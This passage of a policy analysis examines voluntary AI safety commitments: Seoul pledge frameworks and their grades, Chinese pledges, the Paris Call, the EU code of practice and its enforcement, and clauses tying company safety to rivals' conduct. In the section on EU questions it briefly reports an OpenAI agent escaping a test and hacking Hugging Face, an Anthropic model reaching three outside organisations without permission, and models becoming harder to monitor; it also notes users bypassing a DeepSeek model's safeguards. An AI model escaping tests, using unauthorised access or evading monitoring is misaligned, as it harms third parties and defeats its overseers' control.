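At most eight of the 12 companies with frameworks wrote their first one because of the pledge, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul summit and Magic had published its own months before it signed. The dates suggest that the pledge influenced several of those eight. More than half of the 12 frameworks appeared in 2025, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review backed by governments, and five of those came out around the time of the Paris summit. Companies may also have expected laws to require frameworks soon, but that would not explain why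 so many published in the same few days. This timing is better evidence that a pledge changed what companies did than anything in the record of the White House pledge.

The six companies that published nothing faced no formal consequence, and neither government had promised to expel a signatory. The deadline was the February 2025 summit in Paris, where companies were supposed to account for themselves in front of governments, but by then the host had other priorities. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a marked shift from safety toward AI adoption. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that presentations on companies' safety frameworks were hastily organized in hotels around the city, away from the main venue.

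Some of the six may have had little to report. Microsoft, for example, had hired most of Inflection's staff two months before Inflection signed. Mistral has less of an excuse, because it was still developing and releasing advanced models.

### xAI's draft and its final policy

xAI met the deadline only if a draft counts. It published one in February 2025 and said it would issue a revised version within three months, but the final policy did not appear until August. By then, xAI had released a new model, Grok 4.

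Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions. The draft set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4, released in July, scored above them on tests of hacking ability. The final policy, a month later, omitted the thresholds. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, although it had promised to share its test results.

xAI did not break a threshold that was in force, because the draft was never final. It may have had a good reason for the change, such as discovering that the test measured the wrong thing. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to revise their approaches but promised to explain any changes publicly. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that drops a limit just after exceeding it is correcting a mistake or avoiding the limit.

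xAI was not the only company to loosen its policy. Stelling and colleagues found other revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. If a company can rewrite its framework without giving reasons, its original promise not to deploy a dangerous model is worth much less.

### How good the frameworks are

A company could meet the deadline with a document that committed it to almost nothing. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the French nonprofit SaferAI, therefore graded the content of all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the largest risk it will accept. The criteria cover four areas, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

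Two researchers scored the frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, then two others checked all the results for consistency. A passing mention earned 10 percent, and a well-developed commitment with minor gaps earned 75. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider."

| Company | Overall | Treating risks | Governance | Analyzing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
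| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 23% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% | 14% | 12% |
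| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 7% |

The median score was 18 percent. The standard was deliberately demanding, because it came from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its Seoul promise. A more useful benchmark is a framework that matched the companies' best existing provision on every criterion, which would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best provisions would have earned 75 percent and the median was 20. Appointing an executive responsible for risk does not require a scientific breakthrough, yet only Anthropic described such a role in any detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits.

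Companies that published on time did not write better frameworks than those that were late. Naver published in 2024 and scored 10 percent, while xAI was late and scored 16. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already had frameworks when they signed, averaged 29 percent, compared with 16 percent for the other nine. The pledge may well have persuaded more companies to publish, but the frameworks it added were weaker. The early and late joiners in Climate Challenge differed in a similar way.

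The frameworks are weakest on thresholds, which were supposed to be the main advance over the White House pledge. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and several judged risk partly by what competitors had already released. The Seoul text let companies define thresholds by a model's abilities alone, so a framework can satisfy it without stating how much risk the company considers acceptable.

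The grades have limits. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, but a grader will naturally find its own advice persuasive. They also graded only the frameworks, so a company could score well by writing down good procedures and then ignoring them, or by setting its thresholds far too high. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, covered more safety work and gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google. SaferAI's scores for Anthropic apply to its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

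There is much less evidence on what companies actually do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) covers five signatories with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rated two of the five as having substantially implemented their policies, but it based that rating on the companies' own survey answers. A third was still implementing its policy, and the institute could not tell how much of their policies the other two had implemented.

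California's SB 53 has since made publishing a framework a legal duty for the largest developers, and it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to give theirs to regulators. Such laws make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but they also give it a reason to write a vaguer one, since it cannot easily be fined for failing to do something it did not promise.

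### The developers that did not sign

The Seoul signatories included nearly all of the leading American developers. Zhipu was at first the only Chinese signatory, and two more Chinese companies joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, never signed. By the start of 2025, all three had released models that rivaled the best in the West, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). Most of the major American signatories published something, but none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025.

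This gap matters more because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot let anyone download their best-known models. As with DNA orders, someone whom a signatory refuses can turn to a company outside the pledge. They can then also download a model and try to remove any safeguards it has. Singer notes that users easily bypassed the safety rules of an early DeepSeek model, which reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine.

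The missing signatures are not evidence that these companies refused to take precautions. Singer reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he does not think they stayed out for lack of interest. A Chinese company might reasonably hesitate to sign a document that foreign governments drafted and its own government has not endorsed. Seven months later, many of these companies had a domestic version to sign.

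### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released its own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Seventeen companies signed at first, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and a subsidiary of ByteDance. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed the Seoul commitments, so the two pledges together cover 34 companies. Moonshot was not among the first 17 and had not signed the Seoul commitments either.

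AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives an English text with six commitments. Companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before releasing or updating them, protect data, secure their infrastructure, tell the public what their models can and cannot do, and support safety research. Singer finds some passages identical to the Seoul text and thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones.

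However, the Chinese companies did not promise to withhold a model that fell short of the "realistic safety risk baselines" they agreed to define. They also set no date for publishing anything. Their testing commitment prioritizes a model's general reasoning and its reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A model could pass every such test and still be able to help someone make a weapon. Singer suggests that Beijing may have considered red lines too restrictive when it wanted AI to lift the economy.

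In other ways the Chinese pledge goes further. It covers AI models in general, so a company slightly behind the frontier is still covered. Its signatories also pledge safety measures suited to open-source releases, a subject that the Seoul text leaves out and where the Chinese developers matter most.

The pledge also has a different relationship to the state. It was announced by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, which also guides the alliance. Singer says that an earlier pledge by the alliance, from around 2020, laid the groundwork for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In the economic models of voluntary agreements, companies sign to prevent a law. A Chinese company may sign because it expects a law and wants to be on good terms with the officials who will write it. That gives it a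 reason to join, but not necessarily to do more than the officials ask.

### Convergence, or promises without much follow-up

Singer sees the two pledges as converging. China often launches a domestic version of an international idea before accepting the international one, because policies need Chinese origins to be seen as legitimate at home. In 2023, for example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the declaration of the first AI safety summit, in Britain. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined ten days after his article appeared, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not.

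AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written later in 2025, is more skeptical, noting that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. In July 2025, a new national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, reissued the domestic pledge with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign the new version. The association had no dedicated staff or budget at that point, so it could not check whether signatories complied.

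DeepSeek's absence may be less significant than it seems. One reply is that the second text was a plan for future work, which companies had not yet had the chance to sign. But its opening, published by the Chinese technology site ITHome, reads much more like a pledge, with members of the association "solemnly" launching a set of commitments. A stronger point in the same reply is that DeepSeek and other large signatories of the first version disclosed through CAICT in July 2025 how they had carried it out. If so, the Chinese signatories did follow up within seven months, though each company was describing its own compliance. These disclosures are not a substitute for a framework specifying when a company would hold a model back. Stelling and colleagues found that neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had published one.

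The most substantial Chinese framework came from outside the pledge. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed process for managing frontier risks, along with the results of tests on Chinese and foreign models. The lab used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute and studied many of the same dangers as British and American researchers. This supports Singer's view that safety ideas are spreading across borders. But the lab is not one of the 17 companies, and its work provides little evidence of whether those companies test their own products the same way.

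Both accounts fit the evidence. Chinese and Western developers now use similar terms to describe the precautions a responsible company should take, but only some Western developers have published conditions under which they would stop. Western readers also know less about what Chinese companies do, partly because much of the information is available only in Chinese, so a lack of visible follow-up is weaker evidence against them than it would be against Mistral.

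### The Paris Call of November 2026

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace on November 9, 2026. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts the call builds on. Six countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. So did ten companies, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026): Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The declaration stayed open to new signatures. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatories but leaves out Sakana AI.

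Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had both signed the Seoul commitments and, six weeks before the Paris meeting, President Trump's accord. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to sign both the accord and the Paris Call.

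The declaration's ten signatories therefore covered less of the frontier than the seven companies that made commitments in July 2023. Synthesia makes videos with AI-generated presenters, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other developers' models. These three can usefully promise to share information about incidents, but they do not build the kind of model that worries governments most. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer, so the declaration missed a large part of the frontier.

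The developers that signed promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to set up ways to shut a model down, including during training and while only their own staff are using it. The shutdown promise is more concrete than anything in the Seoul text. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements," so a company could comply by carrying on as before. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them, but they set no date for either.

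The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit in Paris, objected that the declaration is too weak. As Stanciuc reported, it contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had wanted such limits for some time. In a press release for a campaign to establish international "red lines," CeSIA (2025) argued that only an international agreement could ensure that companies develop and deploy AI safely.

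The objection is strong. In Seoul, companies at least promised to set their own thresholds and to hold back models that crossed them. The Paris signatories cited that promise but neither repeated it nor agreed on a common threshold. In the earlier example of two developers with different limits, a common limit of 1 in 1,000 would keep both models off the market, and the careful developer would no longer lose sales to the other. It would also be much harder for one company to drop a common limit by itself, the way xAI dropped its draft thresholds. But companies would have been less willing to sign a text with a common limit, and Google and Meta did not sign even the Paris text, which had none.

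## The EU code of practice and the companies that refused it

Unlike the Seoul and Paris promises, the European Union's code of practice for AI models is backed by law, so a company that refuses to sign it still has legal duties. These duties come from the EU's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task.

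Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarizes the duties, which took effect on August 2, 2025. Every developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk," must also test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risks include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to a Commission statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Developers get extra time to comply for models on the market before that August (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

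The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the code turns them into specific measures. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety chapter matters only to the few developers of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses has to convince the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that its other methods also comply.

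### The list of signatories

In August 2025, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed by August 2025 and still listed | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
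| Added since August 2025 | AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA |
| No longer listed | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
| Safety chapter only | xAI |

The eight missing companies were all still on the European Commission's list in April 2026, so they disappeared from it around the time enforcement began. They may have withdrawn, which the code allows at any time, or the AI Office may have removed companies that do not make general-purpose models. They made up almost a third of the original signatories, but none is a frontier developer, so the code's coverage barely changed.

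Only nine of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have signed any part of the code. Some of the others may not offer a general-purpose model in Europe. Mistral signed the code, but by the end of 2025 it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The code also calls for such a framework, but the company need not publish it in full.

### What a signature changes

Signing mainly affects how the AI Office supervises a company. The European Commission set out the differences in its guidance on signing.

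| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the AI Act | The same | The same |
| How it shows compliance | Follows the code | Reports its own measures and explains why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code |
| Focus of supervision | Whether it follows the code | Whether its own measures satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and access to models | Fewer expected | Possibly more, throughout a model's life |
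| Slow start in applying the code | AI Office will assume good faith | No equivalent assurance |

The Commission says it needs more detail from non-signatories, including about changes they make to a model after its release, because it knows less about how they comply. Signatories also have a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. The ten-lab game suggests that a voluntary program needs member-only benefits like these.

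Companies can legally refuse to sign the code. Signatories and non-signatories face the same maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, which is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect smaller fines as well as less scrutiny.

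Suppose a developer has revenue of €40 billion, so its maximum fine is €1.2 billion. It sees a 5 percent chance of a €600 million fine and thinks signing would reduce that fine by a third. Signing would therefore save it an expected €10 million in fines. If signing also saves €5 million in lawyers' and engineers' time, the developer gains as long as the extra cost of following the code, compared with complying with the Act in its own way, is below €15 million. A company that expects the code to disrupt how it trains its models could easily estimate a higher extra cost.

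Some lawyers doubt that the choice is really voluntary. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* cites Barry Scannell and Leo Moore of the law firm William Fry, who note that the AI Office will support signatories that are not yet fully compliant when it might otherwise penalize them. This leniency helps companies that need time to install new security systems, but it also rewards companies for signing before they have done the work. The AI Office reduced this problem by limiting the assurance to the period just after the code's publication.

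### Meta's refusal

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act." His post, reproduced by Mondaq, also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to delay the rules. Kaplan did not name the measures he objected to, so his claim is hard to check.

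Copyright is one possible reason for refusing to sign. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reports that companies that sign the code agree not to train on pirated material and to respect creators' requests to leave their work out of training data. A developer might fear that signing would help plaintiffs in a copyright case. But OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, although authors have also sued them over training data.

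Meta has a very large business in Europe, so indifference to the region does not explain its refusal to sign the general-purpose code. It also signed a separate EU code in 2026 on marking AI-generated content, according to CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Meta signed the White House and Seoul safety commitments too, and its chief executive drafted the American accord of September 2026. No regulator enforces those three agreements, whereas the AI Office checks compliance with the general-purpose code and can impose fines under the AI Act.

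Whether Meta is free riding depends partly on whether Kaplan is right that the code goes far beyond the Act. If he is right, signatories pay for extra precautions that Meta avoids, and Meta still benefits from any public trust those precautions create. If he is wrong, Meta has to take equally good precautions anyway and saves little by refusing. Meta's explanation to the AI Office of how it complies would be useful evidence, but it is not public.

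In SaferAI's grading of companies' safety frameworks, most of which were written before the code was finished, Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, which all signed the code. Meta's written safety policy is thus no evidence that it refused because it was unusually careless. A legal objection is therefore the best-supported explanation, although a company can sincerely object to a rule and also want to avoid the burden of complying with it.

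### xAI's partial signature

xAI accepted the safety chapter and rejected the other two, accusing the code of "overreach," according to TechInformed. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright, and it gets the benefits of signing only for safety.

xAI signed the part of the code that covers severe risks, so it could be a free rider there only by failing to comply. Its record under the Seoul commitments gives some reason for concern. It dropped its draft thresholds, and nobody could make it explain why. The AI Office can now demand information about how the company manages its risks, and can fine it for breaking the Act.

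Dividing the code into separate chapters probably helped the EU. If xAI had been forced to accept or reject the whole code, its objections to the copyright rules might have kept it from signing the safety chapter too. But separate chapters also let a company choose the one it finds easiest to follow. For xAI, that may have been the safety chapter, because it had already published a draft safety framework.

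### The missing Chinese developers

No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, as TechInformed noted, and none of the large Chinese developers had joined by September 2026. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, unlike Meta, did not explain their absence in a prominent public statement, so their motives are harder to judge.

Indifference is a plausible explanation for DeepSeek and Moonshot. A company with few customers or assets in Europe has less to gain from friendly supervision there, and the Commission would find it harder to collect a fine from it. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. Indifference is a less convincing explanation for Alibaba, whose online marketplace AliExpress sells to Europeans and has already faced proceedings under another EU law. As with the Seoul text, Alibaba may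 have been reluctant to sign a foreign document.

These developers may gain from the trust that signatories earn, but they are free riders only if they also skip the precautions. The AI Office can question them about those precautions even if they haven't signed, because the Act binds them whenever they put a model on the EU market.

### The first information requests

The European Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, impose fines and have a model taken off the market. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical discussions and will use its powers when these are not enough.

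The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The Commission did not name the companies, and a request does not mean that it suspects a particular violation. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

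Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, gave more detail in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or answered its informal questions.

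According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine only if it fails to answer that one.

By these accounts, the Commission chose which companies to question based on what their models could do and whether they had already provided information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, also reports that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties. None of these criteria depends directly on whether a company signed the code.

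Signing could still have mattered indirectly. Virkkunen said the safety questions did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. If those developers were mostly signatories, non-signatories received a larger number of formal requests, as the Commission had said they might. But without the names, nobody outside the Commission can tell whether that happened.

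### Questions for two signatories

The only named recipients are OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the entire code. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report from October, says the AI Office wanted information about two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations without permission. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, which happened during the companies' own tests.

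In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission promised signatories lighter supervision, but the first two companies known to face its questions were both signatories, and signatories could fairly ask why. Borak reports that Meta's models, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, were involved in recent hacking incidents, but the Commission has not said whether it questioned Meta.

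A good reply to this complaint is that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported serious incidents, and a regulator that ignored those incidents because the companies had signed a code would be protecting signatories over the public. The Commission promised signatories simpler routine supervision, which does not exempt them from scrutiny after an accident. Meta may also have received a request that has not become public.

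The complaint does point to a real danger. Suppose two developers have similar incidents, and only one gives the regulator a detailed account. If that developer then faces months of questions while the other hears nothing, both will disclose less next time. To avoid this, the AI Office has to look for incidents at companies that have not reported any, which takes more staff than reading what companies send it.

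### A small office with large powers

The AI Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit evaluating advanced models had 36 people just before enforcement began. The compliance and advanced-model units together had 71 people, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expected about 40 more positions in 2027. The nuclear industry's INPO has about twice as many employees as the whole AI Office.

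The code makes this shortage easier to manage. If most developers follow one set of measures, the AI Office can compare their reports and save its staff for difficult cases. Each developer that refuses to sign takes more of the office's time, because officials have to study a different method of compliance. A few large holdouts could weaken the supervision of everyone else, even if every holdout obeyed the law.

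It is too early to conclude much from the absence of a major penalty. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that act taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases produced a fine in the first year, but Lawfare argues that they made platforms take the rules more seriously.

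### Whether signing changed what companies did

The Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed the code and are implementing it, and that its discussions with them are meant to improve how they handle risk. It has not published the measurements needed to check this. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has described how its practices match the code, but that description cannot show which practices OpenAI adopted because of the code.

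Other evidence suggests that signing did not make large developers especially open. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller companies had been forthcoming, while larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the training-data summary that the law already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The article did not name the companies, but nearly all the large Western developers had signed by then, so the description probably applied to at least some signatories.

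The summer's hacking incidents are a more encouraging example, though the accounts conflict. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the incidents before they became public, according to Euronext. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. Even if the officials are right, the Act itself requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, so the companies might have reported them without signing the code.

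A group of researchers, campaigners and members of the European Parliament raised a more basic problem in an open letter in November 2026. According to Uuk's summary, the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The group asked the EU to improve its ability to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests. Until the EU can do so, a signatory's report may be detailed and well written without being good evidence of its safety work.

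The legal duties also make the code's effect unusually hard to isolate. A developer may have improved its security because of the code, the Act behind it, or similar laws in US states. Comparing signatories with Meta would remove the effect of the Act, since it binds them all, but Meta is one company and differs from the others in many ways. The AI Office is in the best position to make the comparison because it can see Meta's explanation of its methods and the signatories' reports. It could also check whether xAI, which signed the safety chapter but not the copyright chapter, does better on safety than on copyright.

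## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

The EU's rules apply whether or not a developer signs the code, but developers still write their own safety policies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each made part of its safety policy depend on how careful its competitors are. A holdout can therefore lower safety at other companies as well as at its own.

### What the three policies allow

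OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind had included a looser one in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was still current in December.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
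| Rival conduct that matters | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Competitors' models already make the industry's overall risk high |
| What the company may then do | Relax its own requirements, but keep them stricter than the rival's | Decline to adopt some of its recommended protections | Go ahead on the ground that its own models add relatively little risk |
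| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal councils | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if this argument plays a major role |
| What it must disclose | That it is making an adjustment | Nothing specific to rivals | How its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation |

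OpenAI also has to confirm that the risk has changed and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause may not last, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's change was the largest. Its earlier policy set levels of dangerous ability and the protections each level required, and committed the company to pause if it lacked those protections, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. That commitment applied whatever competitors did. Anthropic told Business Insider that it dropped the commitment because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations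 for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

Rivals' conduct can also raise Anthropic's standard. If the company is clearly ahead in building a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to match their protections and to delay until it can. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are. Companies are most tempted to neglect safety in those conditions. Anthropic may still pause in such a race, but the policy does not require it to.

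None of the three companies has publicly invoked its clause. OpenAI's clause requires an announcement, so its silence is some evidence that it has not invoked the clause. Outsiders can infer little from Google DeepMind's silence. Anthropic's July policy says that the situation the company fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen." The company therefore changed its rule in anticipation of careless rivals.

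### The case for conditional safety

Anthropic starts from the premise that the danger to society depends on what every frontier developer does. It argues that if one developer pauses, others will keep training and releasing models. The developers with the weakest protections will then set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In Anthropic's view, a careful company's pause could therefore leave the world less safe.

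The first premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion depends on leakage, the share of a paused developer's work that moves to rivals. Suppose two developers each do half of the industry's work. The chance of a catastrophe would be 1 percent a year if the careful one did all the work and 3 percent if the careless one did. With the work split evenly, it is 2 percent. If the careful developer pauses and all its work moves to the other, the chance rises to 3 percent. If a third of its work moves and the rest doesn't happen, the chance stays at 2 percent, and if none moves, it falls to 1.5 percent. With these numbers, a pause increases the risk only if more than a third of the paused work moves.

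The careful developer can also keep working without lowering its safeguards. If it lowers them and becomes twice as dangerous, the total risk rises from 2 to 2.5 percent. Leakage justifies this increase only if keeping the safeguards would have driven enough customers to the careless developer. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out most such cases, if the company applies it strictly.

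The claim that a company must stay at the frontier to do good is also open to question. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He says this works best for the leading company, but concedes that it works to some extent from behind and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, cites these concessions to argue that wanting to set an example is a weak reason to race for first place if a company can set one from second.

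### Objections to the clauses

Every developer can point to the risks that others pose. Suppose ten developers each add a 0.1 percentage point chance of catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that nine-tenths of the danger would remain if it stopped, yet together they are responsible for all of it. Under its policy, Anthropic assesses how much risk its models add given the risks "unavoidably" posed by other systems. But a competitor's risk is avoidable if that competitor would have stopped had Anthropic done so, and the competitor may be making the same calculation about Anthropic.

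OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the offending rival still allows it to weaken its safeguards, but only to a point. Suppose three developers' safeguards rate 10, 9 and 4 out of 10. If the first two adopt OpenAI's clause and use it fully, both can drop to 5. The least careful company, which signed nothing, then determines how far the other two can lower their safeguards.

The judgment is also self-serving, because the company that would lose money by waiting decides whether a competitor's safeguards are good enough, often without being able to see them properly. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that his worries did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust partly addresses this conflict, since its members have no financial stake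 in the company. Outside review does less to address it, because the policy requires review only when a report covers models that cross the threshold for automating AI research and omits important information, or when the trust asks for it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic for abandoning earlier commitments in its rewrite, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. A conditional promise helps only if competitors believe it, and they have less reason to believe a company that has already withdrawn an unconditional one. Anthropic can reply that a promise it would not have kept was worth little anyway, and that admitting this was more honest than waiting for a crisis.

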